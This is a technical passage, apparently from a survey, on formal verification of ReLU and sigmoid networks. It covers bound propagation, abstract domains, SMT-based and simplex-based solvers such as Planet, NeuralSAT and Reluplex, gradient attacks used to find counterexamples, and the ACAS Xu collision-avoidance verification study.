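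Chiu and colleagues distinguish two sources of looseness that help to explain it. Geometric loss comes from replacing the reachable set of pre-activations with a larger shape, and functional loss comes from bounding the ReLUs by linear functions over that shape. They show that α-CROWN has no functional loss over a box of pre-activations, so its remaining looseness comes from the difference between the box and the reachable set.

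In the example that difference is easy to see. The pairs (a, b) that some input produces form the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The bound 0.5·a + 0.5·b + 2 has to be valid at the box's corner (2, 2), where the ReLU outputs add up to 4, but no input leads there. Over the diamond alone, a lower plane is enough:

ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 0.5·a + 0.5·b + 1

Both sides are equal at the diamond's four corners, and the left side is convex, so it cannot rise above the plane between those corners. Substituting the inputs gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum and proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting any neuron.

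This is a multi-neuron constraint, an inequality relating the outputs of several ReLUs. The table compares it with the other methods on both questions. For methods that substitute bounds down to the inputs, the table uses the substituted bounds.

| Method | Range found for y | Lower bound on y − x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | −1 |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | 0 |
| Linear bounds, both lower slopes 0 | [0, 3] | −1 |
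| Linear bounds, both lower slopes 1 | [−2, 3] | −1 |
| α-CROWN, slopes chosen for each bound | [0, 3] | 0 |
| Linear program with triangles | [0, 3] | 0 |
| Triangles plus the joint constraint | [0, 2] | 0 |
| Exact values | [0, 2] | 0 |

In practice, it is difficult to decide which neurons to combine. A layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs, and the computation needed for a joint region grows quickly with the size of the group. α,β-CROWN instead adds cutting planes to its bound propagation. These are inequalities that all true behaviours satisfy but some behaviours allowed by the relaxation violate.

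Boxes are especially wasteful when the property limits perturbations by Euclidean distance, because the input set is then a ball. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image. Semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimisation, can represent balls directly, but Chiu and colleagues consider it too slow for networks of more than about 10,000 neurons.

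Their own method keeps the backward recursion of α-CROWN but requires each linear bound to hold only on the image of the previous layer's shape under the weights, instead of on the whole box. They tested it on five classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). An earlier version of the method relied on special training that limits how strongly outputs react to inputs, but none of these five networks had received it. The verified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a proof of robustness, was 17% to 57.5% higher than with the best previous methods. The improvement suggests that geometric loss was a major limitation of those methods.

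### Sigmoid and tanh

Some networks combine ReLUs with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and tanh, which is a stretched and shifted sigmoid. Neither function has linear pieces, so a verifier can't represent it exactly by choosing a phase, as it can with a ReLU, and has to enclose the curve between lines.

For positive z the sigmoid bends downwards, so a chord between two points of the curve lies below it and a tangent lies above it. On [0, 2], for example, the chord is 0.5 + 0.190·z, and the tangent at z = 1 is approximately 0.534 + 0.197·z. The gap between these lines averages about 0.04 on this interval. For negative z the curve bends upwards, so the chord lies above it and the tangent lies below it.

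When zero lies strictly inside the interval, the chord may cross the curve and fail as a bound. On [−2, 2], the verifier can instead draw the upper line from the left end of the curve to touch it near z = 0.92. By symmetry, the lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve near z = −0.92. If a line's touching point would fall outside the interval, the chord is a valid bound in place of that line.

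DeepZ uses a different enclosure because a zonotope needs parallel lines. One line passes through each end point of the curve, and both have the smaller of the two end slopes. On [0, 2] this slope is 0.105 and the vertical gap between the lines is 0.171, about four times the average gap between the chord and tangent. But the enclosure gives the exact output range, from 0.5 to 0.881, whereas the tangent at z = 1 reaches 0.928 at the right end.

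### From AI2 to networks with millions of neurons

With AI2, Gehr and colleagues brought these domains to convolutional networks. For each unstable ReLU, AI2 cut the current shape into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z < 0, applied the matching phase to each part, and enclosed the results in a single new shape. They tested 20 networks on a fairly mild perturbation, in which pixels that were already bright could become brighter. AI2 proved robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, and it proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes. For networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it took a few minutes where Reluplex took hours, although AI2, unlike Reluplex, is incomplete.

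Singh, Gehr and colleagues designed DeepZ's direct formula because enclosing the two parts again was slow and lost precision. They tested it on the first 100 images of each data set, allowing every pixel to change by up to ε. For an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons and ε = 0.1, DeepZ verified 97% in an average of 133 seconds per run. For a smaller MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons, it also verified 97% at ε = 0.1, but 79% at ε = 0.2 and 37% at ε = 0.3. Both networks were trained with DiffAI, which makes networks easier to verify, so these figures do not predict what DeepZ would prove about an ordinarily trained network. DeepZ also accounts for floating-point rounding by storing each coefficient as a small interval rounded outwards.

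In *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) described DeepPoly as a combination of floating-point polyhedra with intervals. Two years later Müller and colleagues moved the analysis to graphics processors in a tool called GPUPoly, which they designed to cover every rounding mode and every order of floating-point operations. GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds.

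The largest runs used Scepter, a framework that Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues present in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Much of the work in such an analysis depends only on the network's architecture, so Scepter does this part once and reuses the resulting program for different weights and input regions. It completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation completed had about 968,000. The resulting bounds may still be too loose to prove a given property, but speed helps indirectly because a faster analysis can process more and smaller input regions. Scepter proved all 80 properties in a controller benchmark, each within 19 seconds, by repeatedly dividing the input set. The same procedure with auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind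 α,β-CROWN, proved 12 within a limit of 25 seconds. Scepter's guarantee that it reproduces the original analysis's bounds assumes exact arithmetic.

### The domains in current tools

At VNN-COMP 2026 the leading verifiers all used bounds of this kind, usually together with splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on CROWN and α-CROWN. Vibecheck came second and combines zonotopes, optimised ReLU slopes and star sets. A star set is a zonotope whose noise symbols must also satisfy a list of linear constraints, so it need not be symmetric. NNV came fifth and nnenum eleventh, and both use star sets as their main representation. NeuralSAT, by Duong and Nguyen, came fourth and uses an SMT-style search to generate cases and an abstraction to check them.

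PyRAT, which came third, relies on several zonotope domains. Its developers credit them with making the new VNN-LIB 2.0 properties manageable, including those that compare several networks. Shared noise symbols help with such comparisons. If two copies of a network receive the same value of x2, both can use the same symbol for it, and whatever their outputs have in common cancels when the verifier subtracts one from the other. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but do not say the same of the graphics processors it also uses for large networks.

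CORA, in sixth place, propagates many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor. It replaces each activation function with a linear approximation plus an interval for the error. If the output set overlaps the unsafe region, CORA divides inputs and neurons into cases. It also works back from the unsafe outputs to enclose the inputs that could cause them, so later passes can cover a smaller region. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA to language models.

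The ranking does not show which domain is best, because the score is a sum over benchmarks and PyRAT entered all 30 while CORA entered only 19. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry by Kaulen, is a more direct test of what bounding alone can do. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither gives a proof. It came ninth out of 13 tools without any splitting.

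## Searching for a counterexample with an SMT solver

Loose bounds don't settle whether a property holds, so a verifier also needs to look for counterexamples. Most tools start with a gradient attack, which can find violations quickly but can't prove that none exist. If the attack fails, they begin a search that can do either.

### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step from an input x:

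x' = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

J is the loss function used in training, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. The gradient ∇J points in the direction in which J rises fastest, and sign replaces each of its coordinates with −1, 0 or 1. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller such steps and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it.

One can attack the false property y ≤ 1.9 in the example network by following the gradient of y. At (0.3, 0.1) both neurons are active, so y = 2·x1 and the gradient is (2, 0). With a step size of 0.5, the attack moves to (0.8, 0.1) and then to the edge of the square at (1, 0.1), where y = 2. But at (−0.5, 0) both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves. This is one reason to restart from many random points.

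An attack runs the network, so any counterexample it finds is a failure of that program in that environment. A failed attack proves nothing.

NeuralSAT first looks for a counterexample by random sampling without gradients, then by projected gradient descent, and starts its main search only if both fail. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) reports that NeuralSAT found counterexamples to all 136 properties known to be false, more than any other verifier tested. This count includes any that the main search found.

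### Searching a grid, layer by layer

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues wanted a search that covers the whole region around an image. Their tool, DLV, starts from the original image and repeatedly applies manipulations, each of which changes some coordinates by a fixed step. It checks the label at every point it reaches. They call a sequence of these points a ladder, which ends when the next step would leave the region.

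A search that finds no label change proves that the label is constant throughout the region only if three conditions hold. The search must try every manipulation at every point it reaches, and the boxes spanned by the steps must together cover the region. The steps must also be minimal, which means that a box whose two end points have the same label contains no label change. Huang and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient.

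Without minimal steps, a search that finds no counterexample rules them out only at the points tested. The DLV paper demonstrates this with a network that classifies points as above or below a curve. Around the input (3.59, 1.11), each coordinate could change by up to 1, in steps of 1. All nine resulting points had the same label, although the region contained points with the other label. DLV then varied two of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer and mapped the results back to inputs, and one of these inputs had the other label.

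This is the purpose of working layer by layer. The region in each layer has to cover the region from the layer before, and its steps have to be at least as fine. DLV uses the SMT solver Z3 to find suitable regions and steps.

For images with 8-bit pixels, the smallest possible step is one brightness level, so a search over all such changes would be conclusive. But that would be exhaustive testing, which is infeasible for a 784-pixel image. Huang and colleagues accept that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and in their experiments they required the refinement condition to hold only up to a chosen precision and varied only some of the neurons. For a digit classifier, they selected at most 150 of the 21,632 neurons in the first layer. For VGG16, a large image classifier, they selected 20,000 of about 3.2 million in the second layer and reported one street sign as safe. That result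 covers only the selected neurons and steps, so it does not prove that the image is robust.

According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), later work can guarantee minimal steps by using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the output cannot change enough between neighbouring points to alter the label, the points between them need not be tested.

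In the example network, y ≤ 2 at all nine points with coordinates −1, 0 or 1. Checking these points is enough here to prove y ≤ 2.5 over the reals, because y is convex and a convex function on a square is largest at a corner. Most networks have negative weights after a ReLU and are not convex, so this argument rarely applies.

### How an SMT solver divides the problem

An SMT solver covers the input set without choosing sample points. It combines a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false variables, with a theory solver, which handles numbers. For a ReLU network, each neuron gets one true-or-false variable for its phase.

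The SAT solver works on clauses, each of which is an "or" of conditions, such as "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". The solver decides a phase for some neuron and looks for clauses in which all conditions but one are now false. The remaining condition must be true, so the solver sets it, a step called unit propagation. If every condition in a clause becomes false, there is a conflict, and the solver has to undo a decision.

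The theory solver translates each phase into linear constraints, such as a ≤ 0 and ReLU(a) = 0 when a is inactive. It checks whether any input satisfies these constraints together with the negated property. If none does, the chosen phases cannot occur together in a counterexample, and the solver adds a conflict clause that forbids the combination. The solver returns unsat if a conflict remains when there are no decisions left to undo, and sat if every neuron has a phase and the constraints still have a solution. This loop is called DPLL(T), where DPLL is the SAT method named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and T stands for "theory".

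Conflict clauses also let the solver undo several decisions at once. Duong and colleagues give an example with four clauses, here written as rules:

- If neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is active.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- If neuron 2 is active, neuron 4 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are not both active.

Suppose the solver's third decision made neuron 5 inactive and its sixth made neuron 1 active. Unit propagation then makes neurons 2, 4 and 3 active, which breaks the last rule. The solver traces the conflict back to these two decisions and adds the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". The fourth and fifth decisions did not contribute to the conflict, so the solver returns to the state just after the third decision and immediately makes neuron 1 inactive.

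The solver uses the theory of linear arithmetic over the real numbers, so an unsat verdict applies to the idealised network. Bit-level encodings of floating-point arithmetic are a separate approach.

### The search on the example network

To prove y ≤ 2.5, the solver can look for an input with y ≥ 2.5 rather than y > 2.5, because linear programs don't allow strict inequalities. If no input gives y ≥ 2.5, then none gives y > 2.5.

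| Phases set so far | What the theory solver finds | Clause learned |
|---|---|---|
| none | y could be as high as 3 | none |
| a inactive (decision) | y = ReLU(b) ≤ 2, a conflict | a is active |
| a active (forced), b inactive (decision) | y = ReLU(a) ≤ 2, a conflict | b is active |
| a and b active (both forced) | y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, a conflict | no decisions left, so unsat |

The first conflict rules out both combinations in which a is inactive, before the solver has assigned b a phase. This requires the theory solver to have the bound ReLU(b) ≤ 2. In a plain encoding, the output of a ReLU without a phase has no upper bound, so the solver would have to check all four combinations.

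This difference is decisive for a network with 300 neurons. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the general-purpose SMT solver cvc5 did not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours. Specialised verifiers therefore give the theory solver more information about undecided neurons or, like Reluplex, build the ReLU into the simplex method.

### Planet

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, which adds a linear approximation of the whole network to the problem. The approximation encloses every undecided ReLU in the triangle described in the previous section. Planet also supports max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs.

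Planet includes the negated property when it computes bounds. It minimises and maximises every neuron's value under all the constraints, uses the results to draw smaller triangles, and repeats. In the example, the first triangles give y ≤ x1 + 2, so any input with y ≥ 2.5 must have x1 ≥ 0.5. Since x2 lies between −1 and 1, a and b must then both be at least −0.5. Over [−0.5, 2] the upper line of the triangle is 0.8·z + 0.4, which gives

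y ≤ 0.8·(a + b) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

No input can make y reach 2.5, so the solver returns unsat without deciding the phase of any ReLU. Without the negated property, the upper bound on y would stay at 3. The narrower bounds apply only to possible counterexamples, not to every allowed input.

If tightening does not settle the question, a modified version of the SAT solver MiniSat searches over phases. After each decision, Planet propagates lower and upper bounds through the network to determine whether other phases follow. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, much less than solving a linear program. Planet checks the linear program only when no more phases follow.

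An infeasible linear program shows that the current phases conflict, but often only a few of them cause the conflict. Planet finds a small set of these by elastic filtering. It gives each neuron's phase constraints a slack variable, which measures how far they are violated, and minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. It then makes the constraints with the largest slack strict and solves again, repeating this until the program becomes infeasible. The phases made strict form the conflict clause. A shorter clause is more useful because it excludes more combinations of phases.

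A feasible program can also produce a clause. Planet looks for a solution that keeps the outputs of the undecided ReLUs as small as possible. If some output is still positive, at least one of those neurons must be active. In the example, the two outputs must add up to at least 2.5, so Planet would learn "a is active or b is active" before making any decision.

Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts collisions between two vehicles. The SMT solver Yices and the commercial optimiser Gurobi were too slow to be practical on their own. With Planet's linear approximation, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Yices also improved but remained slower than Planet, though it was at a disadvantage because it used exact arithmetic. Much of Planet's advantage therefore came from the approximation rather than the search.

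The second test was a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes. Planet took under two minutes to prove that no change of up to 8% in pixel brightness, away from the image's border, would turn a particular 3 into a 4. At 12% it reached no verdict in four hours. Ehlers also searched for images that the network scores as a 2 by a wide margin over every other digit:

| Required margin | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
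| 20 | image found | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | image found | 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | no verdict | stopped after 4 hours |
| 50 | no such image exists | 4 min 41 s |

The difficult queries were those near the largest margin the network can reach, where counterexamples are rare and loose bounds cannot rule them out.

Planet's proofs concern the real-valued network, but Planet calculates in binary64. Its only protection against rounding errors is a fixed margin of 0.0001 in comparisons. Ehlers found no disagreement between Planet and Yices, which is reassuring but does not make Planet's arithmetic sound.

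### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT keeps the SAT solver's loop but uses bound propagation for much of the theory solver's work. Duong and colleagues argue that Planet and Reluplex lost the benefits of clause learning by moving case splits into the theory solver. This is hard to reconcile with Ehlers's description, in which Planet learns a clause from every conflict. NeuralSAT and Planet differ more clearly in how they treat undecided neurons.

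After each decision, NeuralSAT solves a linear program that contains only the neurons with known phases. If the program is feasible, NeuralSAT uses it to tighten the input bounds and then propagates optimised linear bounds through the network with the auto_LiRPA library. If the output bounds exclude a counterexample, there is a conflict. Otherwise, NeuralSAT looks for neurons that have become stable and sets their phases without a decision.

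Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose two pre-activations are −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 and x1 + x2 − 1, where x1 lies in [−1, 1] and x2 in [−2, 2]. Both neurons are initially unstable. If the second is active, x1 + x2 is at least 1, which forces the first pre-activation to be at least 0.5. The first neuron must then be active too, so this one decision fixes the phases of both neurons.

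NeuralSAT restarts if it has processed 300 cases or run for 50 seconds without an answer. It discards its decisions but keeps the learned clauses, and tries the neurons in a different order. On 60 difficult image-classification problems, it proved 58 within 30 minutes each, compared with 38 without restarts.

Both versions learned clauses, so this experiment measures the value of restarts, not of clause learning. α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses, proved all 60. Duong and colleagues point out that in their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause contained 16 phases and could exclude 2^62,448 combinations. This is only one in 65,536 of all the combinations.

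Later versions of NeuralSAT reduced the number of decisions. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, added a more thorough search for neurons that become stable once some phases are known. Their version also explores several branches in parallel. With these changes and improved restarts, it solved 12 times as many problems as the original.

The 2025 version of NeuralSAT divides the input ranges if a network has few inputs, and passes small ReLU networks directly to an integer-programming solver. In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer compared it with α,β-CROWN on the 2024 competition benchmarks. NeuralSAT proved 1,296 properties and refuted 981, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,298 and refuted 982. NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout, whereas α,β-CROWN's developers had adjusted about ten parameters per benchmark. With its default settings,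 α,β-CROWN solved only 113 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, while NeuralSAT solved all 186.

### How much clause learning contributes

PICID is a more direct test because Isac and colleagues added clause learning to an existing verifier, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The SAT solver CaDiCaL chooses ReLU phases, and Marabou checks the constraints.

PICID finds the cause of a conflict without Planet's repeated linear programs. When linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction, and the solver can obtain the weights from its calculation. Only decisions that contribute to this sum need to appear in the clause. In the example, when a is inactive, adding ReLU(a) ≤ 0 and ReLU(b) ≤ 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The only decision involved is the phase of a, so the clause is "a is active".

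The table shows how many queries each tool solved. Marabou produced proofs in the same format as PICID, and neither tool ran in parallel.

| Benchmark | Verdict | Marabou | PICID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | unsat | 82 | 95 |
| ACAS Xu | sat | 40 | 42 |
| Handwritten digits | unsat | 165 | 209 |
| Handwritten digits | sat | 36 | 25 |

The gains were mainly in proofs, plausibly because a proof has to exclude every combination, while a counterexample needs only one. PICID also changed how the solver chooses neurons, so clause learning may not account for all of the improvement. NeuralSAT returned unsat on 135 of the same ACAS Xu queries, using bounding methods that PICID omits because their results are harder to turn into detailed proofs. This suggests that good bounds matter at least as much as learned clauses.

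Analysing conflicts takes time, so *DeepCDCL* (2024) does it in separate threads while the search continues. Each search thread collects any new clauses at the start of its next round.

Learned clauses can also be reused after a query ends. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* proves that a clause remains valid for the same network if the new query adds no allowed inputs and no violating outputs. In the example, the clauses learned for y ≥ 2.5 also hold for y ≥ 2.7. They do not hold for y ≥ 1.9, because the input (1, −1) gives y = 2 with a = 0, so a can be inactive. Reusing clauses made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster on series of related queries, such as searches for the largest safe perturbation around an input.

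## Extending the simplex method to ReLU constraints

Planet and Reluplex both appeared in 2017 and both search over ReLU phases, but they treat a neuron whose phase is undecided differently. Planet encloses the graph of its ReLU in a triangle so that an ordinary linear program can handle it. Reluplex keeps the exact ReLU and modifies the simplex method instead. During the search, a neuron's input and output may violate the ReLU constraint until the solver repairs them. Reluplex's results apply to the network computed over the real numbers.

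### Simplex as a search for a feasible point

Textbooks usually present the simplex method as a way to maximise a linear function. Reluplex needs only the method's first phase, which finds a point that satisfies a set of linear equations and bounds, or shows that none exists.

The solver stores the equations in a tableau, with one variable alone on the left of each. The variables on the left are basic and all others are non-basic. With p for ReLU(a) and q for ReLU(b), the tableau of the example network is:

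a = x1 + x2

b = x1 − x2

y = p + q

Here a, b and y are basic. Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies the equations but may violate some bounds. The solver then tries to repair any violated bounds while keeping the equations true.

The solver can change a non-basic variable directly, because the equations then determine the new values of the basic ones. To change a basic variable, it must first pivot, which means solving that variable's equation for one of the non-basic variables and substituting the result into the other equations. Pivoting y with p turns the last equation, y = p + q, into p = y − q. The solutions stay the same, but y is now non-basic, so the solver can change it directly.

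To raise a basic variable, the solver pivots it with a non-basic variable that has either a positive coefficient and a value below its upper bound, or a negative coefficient and a value above its lower bound. If there is none, the basic variable already has the largest value that its equation and the bounds allow. If that value is still below its lower bound, the solver returns unsat. Once all variables are within their bounds, it returns sat. Poor pivot choices can make the solver cycle forever, but selection rules such as Bland's rule, which always takes the eligible variable with the lowest index, prevent this.

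### What Reluplex adds

The condition p = max(0, a) is not a linear equation, so it cannot be written in the tableau. Katz and colleagues keep a and p as separate variables and record that the two form a ReLU pair. A simplex step may change one without the other.

| Situation | What the solver does |
|---|---|
| A variable is outside its bounds | Repairs it with ordinary simplex steps |
| a and p disagree, and a is non-basic | May set a to the value of p, if p is not negative |
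| a and p disagree, and p is non-basic | May set p to max(0, a) |
| The variable it wants to change is basic | Pivots it with a non-basic variable first |
| The same pair keeps needing repairs | Splits into a branch with a ≤ 0 and a branch with a ≥ 0 |
| All bounds hold and all pairs agree | Returns sat |

The Reluplex implementation repairs all violated bounds before it repairs the ReLU pairs. It counts the repairs and pivots for each pair and splits only when the count reaches five, a number that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. In their small example, a network with two hidden neurons returns its input unchanged for inputs between 0 and 1, and the query is to find an input whose output is at least 0.5. Reluplex finds the input 0.5 without splitting.

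A split also has to relate the two variables of the pair. According to *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), the active branch in Marabou adds the equation p = a and a lower bound of 0 on a, while the inactive branch gives both variables an upper bound of 0.

### A trace with y ≥ 2.5

Interval arithmetic has already put a and b in [−2, 2] and p and q in [0, 2]. (Katz and colleagues also give each equation an extra variable fixed at zero, which this trace leaves out.)

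| Step | x1 | x2 | a | b | p | q | y | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 2.5 |
| Pivot y with p, raise y to 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | p is above 2 |
| Pivot p with q, lower p to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | both pairs disagree |
| Pivot a with x1, raise a to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| Pivot x1 with x2, lower x1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | b and q disagree |

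The first two pivots repair the bound on y, and the other two repair the pair (a, p). The tableau is now x2 = a − x1, b = 2·x1 − a and q = y − p.

Next the solver pivots b with a and raises b to 0.5 to match q. This lowers a to 1.5, so a no longer matches p. Raising a back to 2 returns every variable to its value in the last row of the table. The two repairs undo each other until the pair (a, p) reaches the limit of five, and the solver splits on it.

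If a is inactive, p is 0 and q = y − p must be at least 2.5, which is above its upper bound of 2. If a is active, p is at most 2, so q must be at least 0.5. A ReLU has a positive output only in its active phase, so b is also active and q equals b. Then y = a + b = 2·x1, and y ≥ 2.5 would need x1 ≥ 1.25. Both branches are infeasible, so y ≤ 2.5 over the reals.

### Bound tightening and conflict analysis

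The trace needed only one split because the solver could derive q ≥ 0.5 from the equation q = y − p. It can derive bounds from any row of the tableau in the same way, using interval arithmetic. Bounds also propagate backwards from the output, so the negated property helps to tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons, as it does in Planet.

In the example, the bound q ≥ 0.5 does not depend on the phase of a. A solver that tightened its bounds at the start would derive p ≥ 0.5 and q ≥ 0.5, fix both phases as active, and finish without splitting.

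Bound tightening takes time, and ordinary simplex solvers use it sparingly. Reluplex tightens one variable's bounds after every pivot and goes through all the equations once every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues often saw that, once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived bounds fixed the phases of all the others.

If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch contains no solution. Reluplex then identifies which splits caused the conflict and, like the SMT solvers in the previous section, can undo several splits at once.

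The solver can also take a shortcut with neurons that are almost stable. If a's lower bound is −ε for a tiny ε, the solver can restrict the search to a ≥ 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any counterexample it finds is genuine, but an unsat result is inconclusive because the search leaves out allowed inputs for which a < 0.

### Why the verdicts are correct and the search ends

In exact arithmetic, a sat verdict is correct because pivots and updates preserve the equations, and bounds only tighten during the search. The final assignment therefore satisfies the original constraints.

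To see why an unsat answer is correct, suppose that a counterexample exists. Derived bounds cannot exclude it, because they follow from equations that it satisfies. A split keeps it in at least one branch, because its value of a is either at least 0 or at most 0. In that branch, whenever a basic variable is out of bounds, some non-basic variable can move towards its value in the counterexample, so the solver never declares the branch infeasible. Therefore, if the solver declares every branch infeasible, no counterexample exists.

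The search terminates because the solver splits on each ReLU at most once along any branch, and the limit on repairs stops it from adjusting the same pair forever. A pivoting rule such as Bland's ensures that each round of bound repairs also terminates. Once every ReLU's phase is fixed, only a linear problem remains.

The number of branches can still grow exponentially. Katz and colleagues support their proof of NP-completeness with a translation from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many logical clauses of three conditions each. For conditions q1, q2 and q3 that are each 0 or 1, the expression

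1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. With one such ReLU for each of n clauses and an output that adds the results, the output can reach n only if some choice of inputs satisfies every clause. VNN-COMP has a benchmark of 100 networks based on this idea, which tests verifiers against verdicts known in advance.

### Rounding inside the solver

SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions. Katz and colleagues estimate that this is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, and a large network can need millions of pivots. They therefore built Reluplex on GLPK, an open-source linear-programming solver, and used binary64 arithmetic.

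To limit rounding error, the solver avoids pivots that divide by very small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it also substitutes the current values into the original equations and adds up the discrepancies. If the total exceeds 10^-6, it rebuilds the tableau from the original one with a short series of pivots, which introduces less error than the long series it replaces. Most of the experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

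Katz and colleagues state that these checks do not guarantee soundness, and later users found errors. According to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the verifier Neurify, a rounding bug made Reluplex report false counterexamples for two safe ACAS Xu networks. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) also mentions an incorrect result. Running the network on a reported counterexample easily shows whether it is false, but a false proof provides no input to test. The checks also cover only the solver's arithmetic, not the rounding in the deployed network.

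### The ACAS Xu study

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system originally chose its advisories from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. To save memory, researchers replaced the table with an array of 45 neural networks that takes up less than 3 megabytes. The array has one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost.

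Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The times below add up all the networks for which Reluplex reached a verdict.

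| Property | Requirement | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 394,517 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 1 proved, 35 violated | 82,882 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 28,156 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 12,475 |
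| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | proved | 19,355 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | proved | 180,288 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | violated | 40,102 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | proved | 99,634 |
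| 10 | Distant intruder after strong left: "clear of conflict" | proved | 19,944 |

Of 171 queries, Reluplex proved 130, reported 36 as violated and timed out on five. The 166 completed queries took slightly more than ten days in total. Property 4 took five minutes per network on average, but property 6 took 50 hours for a single network. The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks for each property, ranged from 21 to 69, well below the 300 ReLUs.

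The developers accepted the violations of property 2 because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 showed a disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also found this disagreement, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

Katz et al. compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about whether one output could reach a given value. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds. CVC4 and Z3 answered none within the limit of four hours per query, and Yices and MathSat answered two each. Gurobi, which received an encoding with binary variables for the ReLU phases, answered three within a second each and timed out on the others. According to its logs, it was fast only when it did not have to split cases.

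The time Reluplex took to check local robustness depended heavily on the size of the allowed perturbation. Around one input, it needed 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in each coordinate would not alter the advisory, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. It could also prove robustness around every input at once by comparing two copies of a network, but only for small networks.

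### The same networks in 2026

VNN-COMP still uses these networks and properties. Its 186 queries include properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and each query has a time limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. SuperSimple answered 92, about half, using only a gradient attack and linear bounds, without splitting.

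The competition's results list the queries by number, apparently in order of property and network. If so, α,β-CROWN refuted property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out, in 0.37 seconds, and PyRAT proved property 6 in about 10 seconds. The results also include proofs of property 2 for two of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, although Reluplex had reported counterexamples for 35 of them. At least one of those counterexamples must have been false, which fits the rounding bug described above.

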